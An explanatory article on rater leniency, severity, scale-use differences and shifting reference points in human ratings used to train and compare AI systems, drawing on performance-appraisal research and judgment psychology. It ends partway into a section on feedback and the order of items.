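# Rater Leniency, Reference Points and Scale Differences in Human Feedback for AI

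## What does it mean for one rater to be more lenient than another?

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge the systems' answers, either by scoring a single answer or by picking the better of two. They use these judgments to train the next version of a system or to decide which of two systems is better. A rater is lenient if they tend to score everything higher than other raters would, and severe if they tend to score everything lower. Exam markers and managers writing annual reviews differ in the same way. AI companies usually pool the scores from different raters, which treats an 80 from a lenient rater the same as an 80 from a severe one, even though the severe rater probably thought the answer was better.

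A rater can be a person or a language model, though most of the evidence concerns people. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models score social media comments for hatefulness, using a questionnaire written for humans. The models differed systematically from human raters in severity. Across a larger set of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to be more severe.

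### How ratings train a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot. It is hard to specify in advance what the robot should get credit for, but a person can watch it and react.

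Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes training in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions and answer questions. They then collect human judgments of its answers and use those judgments to train a reward model. A reward model is a second network, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer, that takes in a question and an answer and outputs one number for how good the answer is. In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the language model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The raters take no part in this last step, but if the reward model has learned their habits with the scale, those habits affect every answer it scores.

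The judgments can be scores from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), a thumbs up or down, or a choice between two answers, sometimes with a degree of preference attached. Most developers train on choices and keep scores as supporting information, although some build choices out of scores, by pairing a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. The standard way to get from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores:

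$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. The chance that a rater prefers A is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if r_A is one unit higher. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Comparisons remove some but not all of the problems that lenient raters cause, and those problems are easier to see when raters score answers directly.

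### What goes into a score

Suppose rater *j* scores output *i*. It helps to think of the resulting number as a sum:

score = offset of rater *j* + (slope of rater *j* × quality of output *i*) + disagreement of rater *j* about output *i* + noise

Quality here is latent, which means that nobody observes it and researchers have to infer it from the ratings with a statistical model. It is whatever the raters' judgments of an output have in common, and it need not be an objective fact about that output.

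The simplest model of leniency is an offset, a constant that a rater adds to every score. Raters can also differ in slope, which is how many scale points they use for one unit of difference in quality. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates both numbers for each rater in a set of scores from 0 to 100, using a reward model's prediction as a proxy for quality. Some of those raters compress the scale, some stretch it, and some start from a different baseline. Economists who study happiness surveys have the same problem. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, call the two numbers a "shifter" and a "stretcher", and describe a happiness scale on which one person's 70 corresponds to another's 80. A scale effect is a difference between two raters' scores that comes from how they use the scale and not from what they think of the output.

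"Severe" describes the scores a rater gives, not the rater's moral standards. On Sachdeva and Boudol's hatefulness scale, a severe rater is less likely to give high scores and so lets more comments pass.

The disagreement term is this rater's opinion of this particular output, beyond the quality that everyone sees in it. Raters disagree substantively when they differ on how good, harmful or acceptable an output is. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a digest of the book of that name, illustrates this with two judges who sentence offenders. Judge A is tough in general but softer on certain offenses, while Judge B is lenient in general, though perhaps less lenient than A when the victim was especially vulnerable. If both rank the same ten cases by the punishment they deserve, their rankings will differ, and correcting for overall toughness will not make them match. The book calls this "pattern noise",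 but that name is unhelpful if the judges have reasons for their patterns.

Noise in the strict sense is the part of a score that would change if the same rater scored the same output again on another day. It includes misclicks, lapses of attention and passing moods.

Two other habits fit the equation less well: centrality, which is keeping to the middle of the scale, and extremity, which is keeping to its ends. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) gives the example of a rater who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale. A small slope approximates centrality reasonably well. A rater with an offset of 40 and a slope of 4 would score outputs of quality 1 to 4 between 44 and 56, so real differences between the outputs would nearly disappear from the scores. A straight line is a poorer fit for extremity on a short scale, because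 the rater gives a 1 to outputs below some level of quality and a 5 to those above it.

These habits can vary widely within one project. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where raters scored aesthetic quality from 1 to 5, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Yet they mostly agreed on the order, with each rater's ranking correlating with the group's consensus at between 0.71 and 0.87.

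Raters differ partly because they have different reference points. A reference point is the standard, expectation or recent experience against which a rater judges an output. Someone who compares a chatbot's legal advice with a good lawyer's will probably score it lower than someone who compares it with an older chatbot's. If a rater's reference point stays the same, its effect is included in the rater's offset. If it changes, say after a run of bad answers, the offset changes too, and a single constant per rater is only an average over the session. Reference points can have a large effect. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' evaluations of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance.

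### Three raters and four answers

In an example that leaves out noise for now, three raters score four answers to one question from 0 to 100. Answers 1 to 4 have qualities of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Ann has an offset of 50 and a slope of 10, and Ben has an offset of 20 and a slope of 15. Cara has the same offset and slope as Ann, but she thinks answer 1 is dangerously overconfident and takes 20 points off for it. She likes the caution of answers 2 and 3 and gives each 10 extra points.

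| Answer | Quality | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| 2 | 3 | 80 | 65 | 90 |
| 3 | 2 | 70 | 50 | 80 |
| 4 | 1 | 60 | 35 | 60 |

Ann and Ben rank the answers in the same order, and subtracting 20 from Ben's scores, multiplying by two-thirds and adding 50 always gives Ann's. They disagree only about numbers, so every gap between their scores is a scale effect. Ann's offset is higher but Ben's slope is steeper, so the gap shrinks by 5 points with each unit of quality, from 25 points on the worst answer to 10 on the best. Ann is more lenient than Ben on all four answers, but not by a fixed number of points.

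Cara gives the same four numbers as Ann, in a different order. Both average 75, so anyone who screened these raters by comparing averages would pass Cara and flag Ben. That flags the wrong rater if the aim is to find who holds a different opinion. Cara differs from Ann by 20 points on answer 1 because she thinks the answer could hurt someone, whereas the 20-point gap between Ann and Ben on answer 3 doesn't reflect a difference of opinion.

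The two kinds of gap can also occur together. Ben is a severe rater, but he gives answer 1 ten points more than Cara does. He scores answers of that quality 10 points lower than she does, but her objection to this one takes 20 points off her score.

### When two systems get different raters

Now suppose system A wrote answers 2 and 4, and system B wrote answers 1 and 3. B's answers are better by one unit of quality on average. If the raters scored every answer, Ann would rate B higher (80 against 70), and so would Ben (65 against 50). Cara would rate the two systems equally because of her objection to answer 1.

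But scoring everything twice costs money, so the company splits the work. Ann happens to get system A and Ben gets system B. Ann's scores for A are 80 and 60, which average 70. Ben's scores for B are 80 and 50, which average 65. System A scores five points higher than B, although Ann and Ben both think A is worse.

More data of the same kind does not help. Suppose each score also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. With two answers per system, the noise in the gap between the two averages also has a standard deviation of 10 points, so a five-point lead is weak evidence. With a thousand similar answers per system, that standard deviation falls below half a point. The wrong system still leads by five points, but the lead now looks reliable because the random noise has averaged out.

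Adding raters shrinks the error, provided that items are assigned to raters at random. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is "high-noise and low-bias" compared with feedback from AI models. That may well be true of a large, well-mixed pool, but it is not true of Ann or Ben, and a project in which a few people do most of the rating is closer to their case.

Assigning the same rater to both systems is better still. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this on machine translation. Professional translators had marked the errors in the output of 15 English–German systems, with three translators covering every document. The researchers drew subsets of these ratings to simulate many smaller studies, and measured how often a repeat of a study would agree with all of its significant differences between systems.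 When one rater scored every system's translation of the same document, the rankings were about twice as stable as when the assignment had no constraints. Merely giving each rater an equal share of each system's output, from whatever documents, also helped a lot, which is what one would expect if leniency were doing much of the damage. (A stable ranking can of course still be wrong.)

There is also some evidence that the error has affected comparisons between AI systems. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalyzed ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected for its early work on human feedback. In that data, 15 raters scored the output of 19 sources, mostly language models, on seven-point scales. On raw averages, the best model was T5, which had not learned from human feedback. Once the analysis adjusted for each rater's severity and centrality, two models that had learned from human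 feedback moved ahead of T5 and the human-written reference summaries. The raters who scored the stronger of the two had been harsh. This is a small proof of concept, and many of the summaries had scores from only one rater, so the new order could also be wrong.

### Only the total is on record

The example specifies the offsets, slopes and opinions, but a real dataset contains only the total scores. Ben's 50 for answer 3 came from a severe rater judging a fair answer, so the right response is to rescale it. But a lenient rater like Ann, whose offset alone is 50, could give the same score to a worthless answer, and then the right response is to believe it. She could also give a 50 to an answer she thought was fair if she had a 20-point objection to it, which should be treated as a minority view, or if she had no objection but misread a line, in which case the score should be thrown out.

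Having several scores from each rater narrows the possible explanations, but an analyst can still misread the scores. Even if the analyst knew the true quality of all four answers, the best straight line through Cara's scores would have a slope of 4, while her real slope is 10. The analyst would conclude that Cara uses a narrow part of the scale, and would mistake part of her objection to answer 1 for a quirk in how she uses numbers.

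Subtracting each rater's own average from their scores removes differences in leniency, but it can also remove real differences between systems. If Ann scored only system A and Ben scored only system B, both systems average zero after the subtraction, and B's real advantage disappears. Benjamin and colleagues point out that, in surveys generally, standardizing each person's responses confounds how people use the scale with real differences in what they are reporting.

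*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) splits each reviewer's score at the 2014 NeurIPS machine learning conference into the paper's shared quality, the reviewer's offset, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for offsets and 1.27 for opinion. If that carried over to AI feedback, leniency would be a fairly small problem next to disagreement. But the model doesn't let reviewers differ in how much their scores rise with quality, and it has no separate term for noise, so it counts errors from skimming a paper as opinion.

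The model also has more unknowns than data. It has one unknown for each of the 1,678 papers, one for each of the 1,474 reviewers and one for each of the about 6,000 scores. Cortes and Lawrence estimated them by assuming that each kind of unknown follows a bell curve. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because the scores alone cannot separate the terms. The conference then corrected its scores only for the offsets and left the reviewers' opinions in.

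## What has research on performance appraisal found about lenient and severe raters?

Managers have rated their staff for more than a century, and most research on lenient raters comes from studies of those ratings. The psychologists who ran them soon ran into the same problem as with Ben's scores, because a low rating can result from a severe manager or from an employee's poor work.

### Conflicting definitions

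Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, trace the idea of lenient and severe raters to Kingsbury, who warned in 1922 that some raters mark high or low and others fear to make distinctions. Kingsbury also warned of halo, which is a rater's habit of letting an overall impression of a person affect every item on the form. In 1929 Kneeland called raters "lenient" if they rated well above the midpoint of the scale, and in 1931 Ford added "severe" for those who kept to the low end.

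McNeal (2019), in *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*, recounts that Ford doubted training could make managers rate alike and suggested adjusting their scores afterward until every manager's scores had the same average and spread. This corrects both offset and slope, but it also removes any real difference between a strong team and a weak one. Subtracting each rater's own average has the same flaw.

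Half a century later, researchers still disagreed about what leniency was. Saal and his co-authors reviewed more than 20 articles published in three journals between 1975 and 1977. Some researchers called a rater lenient if the ratings were higher than the employee's behavior warranted, which assumes that the correct rating is known. Others only meant that the average rating was above the midpoint of the scale.

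Researchers most often measured leniency by comparing the average rating with the midpoint of the scale. This makes sense only if the typical employee's performance really falls at the midpoint, and employers try hard to raise it above that by hiring and training good people. Other researchers tested whether raters' averages differed from one another, and a few checked whether ratings bunched at the top of the scale.

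These measures can give contradictory results. Suppose half the raters in a company score everyone high and the other half score everyone low. The overall average is at the midpoint, so the popular measure shows no leniency, even though the raters differ widely. If all the raters are instead too generous by the same amount, their averages match, and comparing them with each other doesn't reveal the leniency.

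The same contradiction turned up in real data. Saal and colleagues had police sergeants rate their subordinates on two kinds of form to see which produced better ratings. One form's ratings were less lenient when measured by average scores or by differences between raters, but the other's were less lenient when measured by bunching.

For feedback on AI, comparing raters with each other is the most useful of these measures because it does not require knowing the true quality of an output. But the raters need to have judged the same outputs, or at least comparable ones.

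### How much of a rating comes from the rater

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, measured how much of the variation in ratings comes from the person who gives them. They had two sets of data, with 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Seven people rated each manager on three dimensions of performance: two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and the manager in question. The purpose of the ratings was to help the managers develop. Scullen and his co-authors divided the variation among five sources:

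- the manager's general level of performance;
- the manager's performance on the particular dimension;
- the individual rater's own tendencies, which they call idiosyncratic;
- the rater's perspective as a boss, peer or subordinate;
- random error.

The analysis attributes high scores to a manager's performance when all seven raters give them, and to the rater's idiosyncrasy when one rater scores the manager high on all three dimensions and the others don't.

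The individual rater accounted for 62% of the variation in managers' scores in one sample and 53% in the other. The manager's performance, general and specific together, accounted for 21% and 25%, and random error for 11% and 18%. The rater's perspective had a small effect among bosses and subordinates and none among peers. A manager's score therefore depended more on who gave it than on how well the manager worked, to the extent that agreement among seven raters measures performance.

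In *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010) disputed that the rater's perspective plays only a minor role. They analyzed two samples with the same seven-rater design, one of which covered 22,420 managers. In that sample, one rater's scores for two different dimensions correlated at 0.81 on average, while two raters' scores for the same dimension correlated at only 0.21 on average. So the individual rater had the largest influence here too. But two bosses' overall impressions of a manager were more alike than a boss's and a subordinate's, and they put the share due to the rater's position at 22% on average, compared with their figure of about 8% for Scullen's study.

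| Source of variation | 2000, sample 1 | 2000, sample 2 | 2010, sample 1 | 2010, sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual rater | 62% | 53% | 49% | 62% |
| Manager's performance | 21% | 25% | 10% | 11% |
| Rater's position | small | small | 25% | 19% |
| Random error and remainder | 11% | 18% | 17% | 12% |

(The columns do not add up to exactly 100%, partly because of rounding.)

The two teams used different statistical models. Hoffman and colleagues argue that the older model can count an impression shared only by bosses, or only by subordinates, as the manager's actual performance. If they are right, performance explains even less of the ratings than Scullen thought, but the share explained by the individual rater hardly changes.

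Most employers rely on supervisors alone for ratings. *The Performance Appraisal Milieu* (Ellington and Wilson, 2017) reports earlier estimates of 43% to 58% for the rater's share in supervisors' ratings.

### What the rater's share contains

These percentages measure idiosyncratic variation, which is everything common to one rater's scores for one manager that no other rater shares. It combines two terms from the earlier equation, the rater's offset and the rater's disagreement about this person, so none of the percentages is an estimate of leniency alone. A boss who gives a manager top marks on all three dimensions may be lenient with everybody, or may admire this manager in particular, with or without good reason.

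Separating a rater's leniency from other sources of variation requires raters who each judge several people, and people who each have several raters. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, used roughly this kind of data from a British manufacturer, where 244 supervisors rated 392 managers. Leniency accounted for 17% to 22% of the variation in ratings, depending on how the researchers combined the items on the form. Supervisors' views of particular managers, apart from their general leniency, accounted for 26% to 34%. Other estimates of leniency are a little higher. Kane and co-authors, whose 1995 work McNeal summarizes, attributed over a quarter of the variation to leniency in ratings of police sergeants, patrol officers and nurses.

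Leniency accounts for perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the variation in workplace ratings, and less than half of the variation due to raters. That is still a larger share than among the NeurIPS reviewers, whose offsets made up under a tenth of the total variation.

Halo probably accounts for much of the rest. The correlation of 0.81 between one rater's scores for different skills is hard to explain without it, although some of that correlation must be real, since people good at one part of a job are often good at others.

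A rater's particular view of an employee can also contain true information. One supervisor may know an employee from meetings with clients and another from managing deliveries, and the employee may be better at one than the other. Both ratings are then right, but the usual analysis treats the difference between them as error. Jackson and colleagues tried to allow for this by using a figure from assessment centers, where trained assessors watch candidates perform several job exercises. In that setting, 34% to 38% of the variation in ratings reflected differences in how candidates did from one exercise to the next. When the researchers treated the same proportion of the supervisors' variation as true information, the ratings looked considerably more reliable. But the proportion comes from a different setting and could be far too high or too low for ordinary supervisors.

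Some of what looks like a rater's own leniency or severity comes from the workplace. Ellington and Wilson studied a state police force in which 119 supervisors rated 804 patrol officers across 58 districts. When they ignored districts, 47% of the variation in ratings seemed to come from supervisors. When they included districts, 28% of the variation was between districts and 17% was between supervisors in the same district. A district's average rating in past years also predicted its ratings of a different set of officers, which suggests that districts had their own norms for what counts as a good score.

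The districts might have differed in the quality of their policing. The officers' experience and the number of cases they brought did not explain the gap, but the number of cases is a poor measure of how well an officer handled them. There were also only about two supervisors per district, so the effects of supervisor and district can be separated only roughly.

Ellington and Wilson also tested whether leniency lasts. They calculated the average rating each supervisor gave in earlier years, leaving out any officer who appeared in the current ratings. This average explained about a fifth of the differences between supervisors. Leniency is therefore a lasting habit, but a correction based on a rater's past ratings would have missed most of the difference between these supervisors.

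### Why some raters are lenient

Raters give higher scores when the scores have consequences. Jawahar and Williams combined 22 studies in 1997 and found, by McNeal's account, that ratings used for decisions such as pay and promotion were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings used for development or research. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 15, that is five points. One possible reason is that managers don't want to deny someone a raise. They may also assume that other managers are inflating their ratings too, and their own reputations may depend on how their teams score.

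The police data also support this. Officers who were up for promotion scored about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, after Ellington and Wilson controlled for experience and caseload. This is weaker evidence, since better officers may be more likely to seek promotion.

Many people also dislike giving bad news. In *Rater leniency and performance appraisal discomfort* (1993), 178 business students rated the other members of their group on three projects and filled in a questionnaire about how uncomfortable they found appraising others. Their leniency was stable, and their discomfort predicted it. Another study that McNeal cites found that raters were more lenient when they knew they would have to give the feedback face to face.

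Raters' personalities are only weakly related to how leniently they rate. Harari and co-authors combined 21 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.25 between a rater's agreeableness and the ratings they gave, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation. The correlations for extraversion and emotional stability were both 0.12. The correlation for conscientiousness was slightly positive, although researchers had expected conscientious raters to be more severe.

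*The Impact of Rater Personality and Purpose of Appraisal on Performance Ratings* (Marmet, 2015) compared the ratings that 138 managers at a consumer products company gave for development and for administrative decisions. No personality trait had a significant overall effect, but the effects of four traits, including ambition and sociability, depended on the purpose of the rating. A sample of this size would often miss a correlation of 0.12, so the lack of a significant overall effect does not contradict the larger review. The differences by purpose suggest that people with a "lenient personality" may be lenient only in some circumstances.

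In 121,038 sets of ratings from a multinational healthcare company, McNeal found that the best workers were not the harshest judges. Raters who thought highly of their own work were, if anything, slightly more lenient. A company that recruits very capable raters should not assume that they will be severe.

### Lower leniency and higher accuracy

A rater can become less lenient and less accurate at the same time, yet much of this research treats leniency as an error and a drop in leniency as an improvement. Suppose three employees deserve a 6, a 6 and a 7 on a seven-point scale, and their manager gives them exactly those scores. The manager is very lenient if leniency is measured from the midpoint of 4. After a course on avoiding leniency, the manager gives them a 4, a 4 and a 5. The measured leniency has almost gone, but every score is now two points too low.

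In early training courses, instructors showed raters lopsided distributions of scores and taught them to recognize these as errors. Latham and other critics objected that raters then forced their scores into the ideal distribution, sometimes at the expense of accuracy.

Agreement between raters is also an unreliable sign of accuracy. Saal and his co-authors cite a 1959 study by Buckner in which raters who agreed closely did not necessarily give ratings that predicted anything. They also cite a 1975 study in which Borman trained raters to avoid halo. After the training, the raters agreed with each other less, but their ratings seem to have become more accurate.

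For this reason some researchers, including Murphy and Balzer in 1989, distinguish leniency error from elevation accuracy, which is how close the level of a rater's scores is to the true level. Measuring elevation accuracy requires true scores, which researchers usually estimate by averaging several experts' ratings of the same performances, made under ideal conditions. Borman introduced this method in 1977, and it is mainly practical in a laboratory.

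The objection has a good reply, but only for leniency measured between raters. If two raters judge the same people and one averages ten points higher, they cannot both have the level right. Comparisons between people they rated separately will be off by ten points, whichever rater is more accurate. Moving both raters to a common level removes that error, even if it makes the more accurate rater's scores worse.

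A common level is enough to decide which of two AI systems is better, but not to decide whether a system's medical advice is safe to release, because the whole pool of raters could be too lenient.

### Training, scales and quotas

The best-supported remedy is frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a common standard. The trainer explains the dimensions of performance, then gives examples of behavior at each level of each dimension. The raters score practice cases and compare their scores with expert scores, often for several rounds. By the end, they should agree on what deserves a 3 and what deserves a 5.

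In 1994 Woehr and Huffcutt combined the early studies in *Rater training for performance appraisal*. McNeal reports the effects as differences between trained and untrained raters, in standard deviations. Frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by 0.83 (six studies) but reduced leniency by only 0.15 (three studies). Courses that just told raters to avoid errors reduced leniency by 0.21. The difference between 0.15 and 0.21 means little with so few studies, but the gap between 0.15 and 0.83 suggests that a course can greatly improve accuracy while barely changing leniency.

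Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, repeated the exercise for frame-of-reference training with over four times as many studies. They again found that it improves accuracy, though the effects McNeal gives are smaller:

- 0.41 for elevation accuracy, which is getting the overall level right;
- 0.45 for differential elevation, which is getting the differences between people right;
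- 0.44 for differential accuracy, which is getting each person's strengths and weaknesses right.

The first figure bears most directly on leniency, and it is much more encouraging than the 0.15 from 1994. The older figure came from checking whether scores bunched at the top. McNeal points out that this can make accurate ratings look lenient, because the employees' real performance may be bunched at the top too.

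Results outside the laboratory are less impressive. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training and had them assess trainees' suturing and knot tying. The training had no significant effect, although a trial this small would usually miss an effect of 0.4. The police supervisors in Ellington and Wilson's study had all received frame-of-reference training, with a refresher every year. Large differences between supervisors and between districts remained, though they might have been larger without the training.

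Employers have also tried to fix the rating form. An anchored scale describes the behavior each number stands for, so a 4 might mean "answers customers within a day" rather than just "good". Raters are less lenient on such scales than on plain numbered ones, but Borman and Dunnette concluded in 1975 that the advantage was too slight to justify the work of writing the descriptions. In 1980 Landy and Farr called for a halt to research on rating formats, and most researchers complied. Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012) returned to the form in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology* with "frame-of-reference scales", which borrow from frame-of-reference training.

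A forced distribution is a cruder method, in which the employer sets a quota for each grade, perhaps 20% at the top and 10% at the bottom, and every manager has to meet it. This eliminates leniency by definition, so an effect size would be meaningless. But a manager with ten excellent employees must put one in the bottom grade, and a manager with ten poor ones must put two in the top grade. Quotas are therefore safe only if every rater's group is about equally good. McNeal cites evidence that rankings are more valid than ordinary ratings, but they have a similar weakness, because an employee's rank depends on who else is in the group.

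### From managers to paid raters of AI outputs

Ratings of AI outputs probably depend heavily on who gives them. In a 1999 review of 79 studies, which McNeal also summarizes, Hoyt and Kerns found that raters accounted for 37% of the variation in ratings on average, and for nearly 50% when they had to infer a quality instead of noting something plainly visible. Raters have to infer helpfulness and harmfulness. The halo effect probably carries over too, since a rater who likes how an answer reads may also score it higher for accuracy without checking the facts.

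The police study suggests that a company hiring raters through two contractors should also send some of the same outputs to both. Each contractor's staff may develop their own idea of a good score, and comparing raters only with colleagues at the same contractor would not reveal the difference.

The motives for leniency carry over less well. A rater who gives a chatbot a low score doesn't have to face it afterward or worry about its pay, so the extra third of a standard deviation that managers add when pay is at stake is a poor guide to AI feedback. Paid raters have other incentives, though. If a company drops raters who often differ from their colleagues, the safest choice is to give scores near the middle, which would produce centrality instead of leniency.

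Two supervisors can disagree about an employee without either being mistaken, because they see different parts of the employee's work. Paid raters of AI responses usually see the same text, so their disagreements come from differences in how they use the scale, how carefully they read, what they know about the subject and what they value. A doctor and a layperson may still get different information from the same medical answer.

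Frame-of-reference training may well work better for people who rate chatbot answers than for managers. In the laboratory studies, raters judged short prepared cases that experts had already scored. Rating chatbot answers is a very similar task, whereas a manager has to remember a year of someone's work.

The figures of 53% and 62% should not be applied to human feedback for AI, because they combine leniency with opinions about particular people. An employer cannot have ten randomly chosen bosses supervise the same employee, but an AI company can send the same answer to ten randomly chosen raters and give each rater many answers. Statistical models such as the many-facet Rasch model can use that overlap to estimate each rater's severity separately.

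## How do reference points move a person's rating?

People judge things by comparison, and what they compare with depends on what they expected and what they have just seen. Psychologists and economists therefore have good reasons to doubt that a rater's severity stays the same from the first answer to the last, as a model that estimates one severity for each rater assumes.

### Gains, losses and expectations

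The best-known theory of reference points is prospect theory, a theory about money that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In it, people value an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size, which economists call loss aversion. People are also less sensitive to differences further from the reference point, so the step from losing $10 to losing $20 feels bigger than the step from losing $1,010 to losing $1,020.

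Applying the theory requires knowing the person's reference point. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, argue that it is what the person recently expected, whereas most economists had taken it to be the status quo, or what the person already has. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even if $50,000 is more than they had before. The direct evidence for this view was limited in 2006. But in nearly all the experiments that seemed to support the status quo, the participants probably expected to keep what they had, so the results fit both views.

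In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a person's utility from an outcome *c* with reference point *r* has two parts:

$$u(c \mid r) = m(c) + \mu\big(m(c) - m(r)\big)$$

Here m(c) is the value of the outcome itself, and the function μ adds to that value for a gain and subtracts from it for a loss. The first part matters because people with low expectations still want good outcomes. The second part means that the same outcome makes a person happier if they expected less.

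Applying the model to ratings is only an analogy, because it describes how people feel about their own outcomes, and a paid rater doesn't have to live with a chatbot's answer. But it shows how a reference point could change a score. Suppose a rater scores an answer by its quality, plus half the amount by which it exceeds expectations or minus the full amount by which it falls short. An answer of quality 3 then gets a 3.5 from a rater who expected a 2, and a 2 from a rater who expected a 4.

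In this example, an answer above the rater's expectation scores 1.5 times its quality, minus half the expectation. A fixed expectation lowers all these scores by the same amount, as an offset does. An answer below the expectation scores twice its quality, minus the whole expectation, so both the offset and the slope are different. A rater with high standards would therefore look severe and would also spread disappointing answers over more of the scale.

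Kőszegi and Rabin also assume that the reference point lags behind what people know. Someone who learns that a long-expected $100 is not coming will still feel the loss five minutes later. If raters' reference points also lag, telling them just before a session that today's model is weak may not lower their standards in time.

### Position in the range and in the ranking

Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed from the 1960s onward, applies directly to rating scales. As Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) describe it, people compromise between two tendencies. They try to use equal parts of the scale for equal parts of the range of items, and they try to use each part of the scale equally often. The notes *theories of contextual judgement* give the usual formula:

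$$J = wR + (1 - w)F$$

$$R = \frac{s - s_{min}}{s_{max} - s_{min}} \qquad F = \frac{\text{rank} - 1}{N - 1}$$

R is the item's position between the worst and the best item, F is its position in the ranking of all N items (counting from the worst), and w is the weight on the range. These three values and the judgment J all run from 0 to 1. According to the notes, w is about 0.5, based on experimental evidence.

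Suppose a rater judges an item worth 40 in two different sets, with w = 0.5:

| Items in the set | Position in range | Position in ranking | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, **40**, 90 | 30/80 = 0.375 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 10, **40**, 70, 80, 90 | 30/80 = 0.375 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.31 |

Both sets have the same item and the same range, but the item beats three others in the first set and only one in the second. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judgments correspond to scores of about 3.3 and 2.3.

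Changing the range also affects judgments. If the best item in the first set were worth 190 instead of 90, the item worth 40 would still be second best, but its judgment would fall from 0.56 to 0.46. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* describes the same two effects in product evaluations. People's judgment of a product depends on whether one product is far more expensive than the rest, and on how many products are close in price to the one they are judging.

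The theory implies a problem for comparing AI systems. If every item in a set improves by 30 points, the range positions and ranks stay the same, and so do all the judgments. Taken literally, this means that a rater who sees only an excellent system's answers would give the same scores as a rater who sees only a poor system's, provided both sets are spread out in the same way. Real raters also remember answers from before the session, which should weaken the effect. How much it weakens depends on how far back their comparisons reach, which the formula does not specify.

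### When examples of a category become rare

The mix of items can also change while someone is rating them. In the first experiment of *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For the first 200 trials, half the dots came from the blue side of the spectrum. That share then fell in steps to 6% for one group and stayed at 50% for the other. By the end, the first group called some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the second group's judgments had hardly changed.

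Six more experiments varied the design:

| Participants | Items | Change for the experimental groups | Effect on the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | Dots | Warning that blue dots would become rarer | Widened |
| 91 | Dots | Some told to stay consistent, some also offered a bonus | Widened |
| 37 | Dots | Sudden fall in blue dots for some | Widened |
| 22 | Dots | Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | Narrowed |
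| 48 | Faces | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 84 | Research proposals | Unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% | Widened |

The task of judging research proposals is the closest to AI feedback, because participants read a text and decided whether it was acceptable. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching, tell them it was a natural remedy for itching, and record their reaction. Participants rejected ambiguous proposals more often once clearly unethical ones had become rare.

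Telling people to answer the same way if they saw a dot again did not reduce the effect, which is worrying. Also offering a $10 bonus to the five most consistent participants reduced it. The coefficient for the shift was about 15 among people offered the bonus, compared with 22 among people who got no instruction. A larger bonus might have reduced it more. All seven experiments used Harvard students, most of whom judged dots or faces that appeared for half a second. Raters with a detailed rubric may be more consistent.

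Range-frequency theory can explain the widening. When half the dots are blue, a dot exactly halfway along the spectrum is halfway up both the range and the ranking, so its J is 0.5. When only 6% are blue, the same dot is still halfway up the range, but it is now bluer than 94% of the dots, so its J rises to 0.72. If people call a dot blue whenever its J is above 0.5, the boundary moves from the halfway point to about 35% of the way along, and they call many purplish dots blue.

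*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reports a later experiment by Levari that supports this explanation. Levari extended the spectrum on the side of the rare category, which lowers an ambiguous item's position in the range and should offset its higher rank. This reduced or eliminated the effect. However, the paper also cites studies that found the effect in judgments of women's body size but not men's. The formula alone cannot explain that difference, so people's existing ideas about a category must also matter.

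Because of this shift, a company that pays people to flag harmful answers could underestimate how much its model has improved. As the model improves, clearly harmful answers become rarer, and raters may start to flag answers they would once have passed. The share of flagged answers would then fall by less than the share of harmful ones.

### Feedback and the order of items

People seem to do the opposite in simulated airport baggage searches. When weapons become rare, people miss more of them and become more reluctant to call an ambiguous object a weapon. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that feedback on whether people were right caused the difference.
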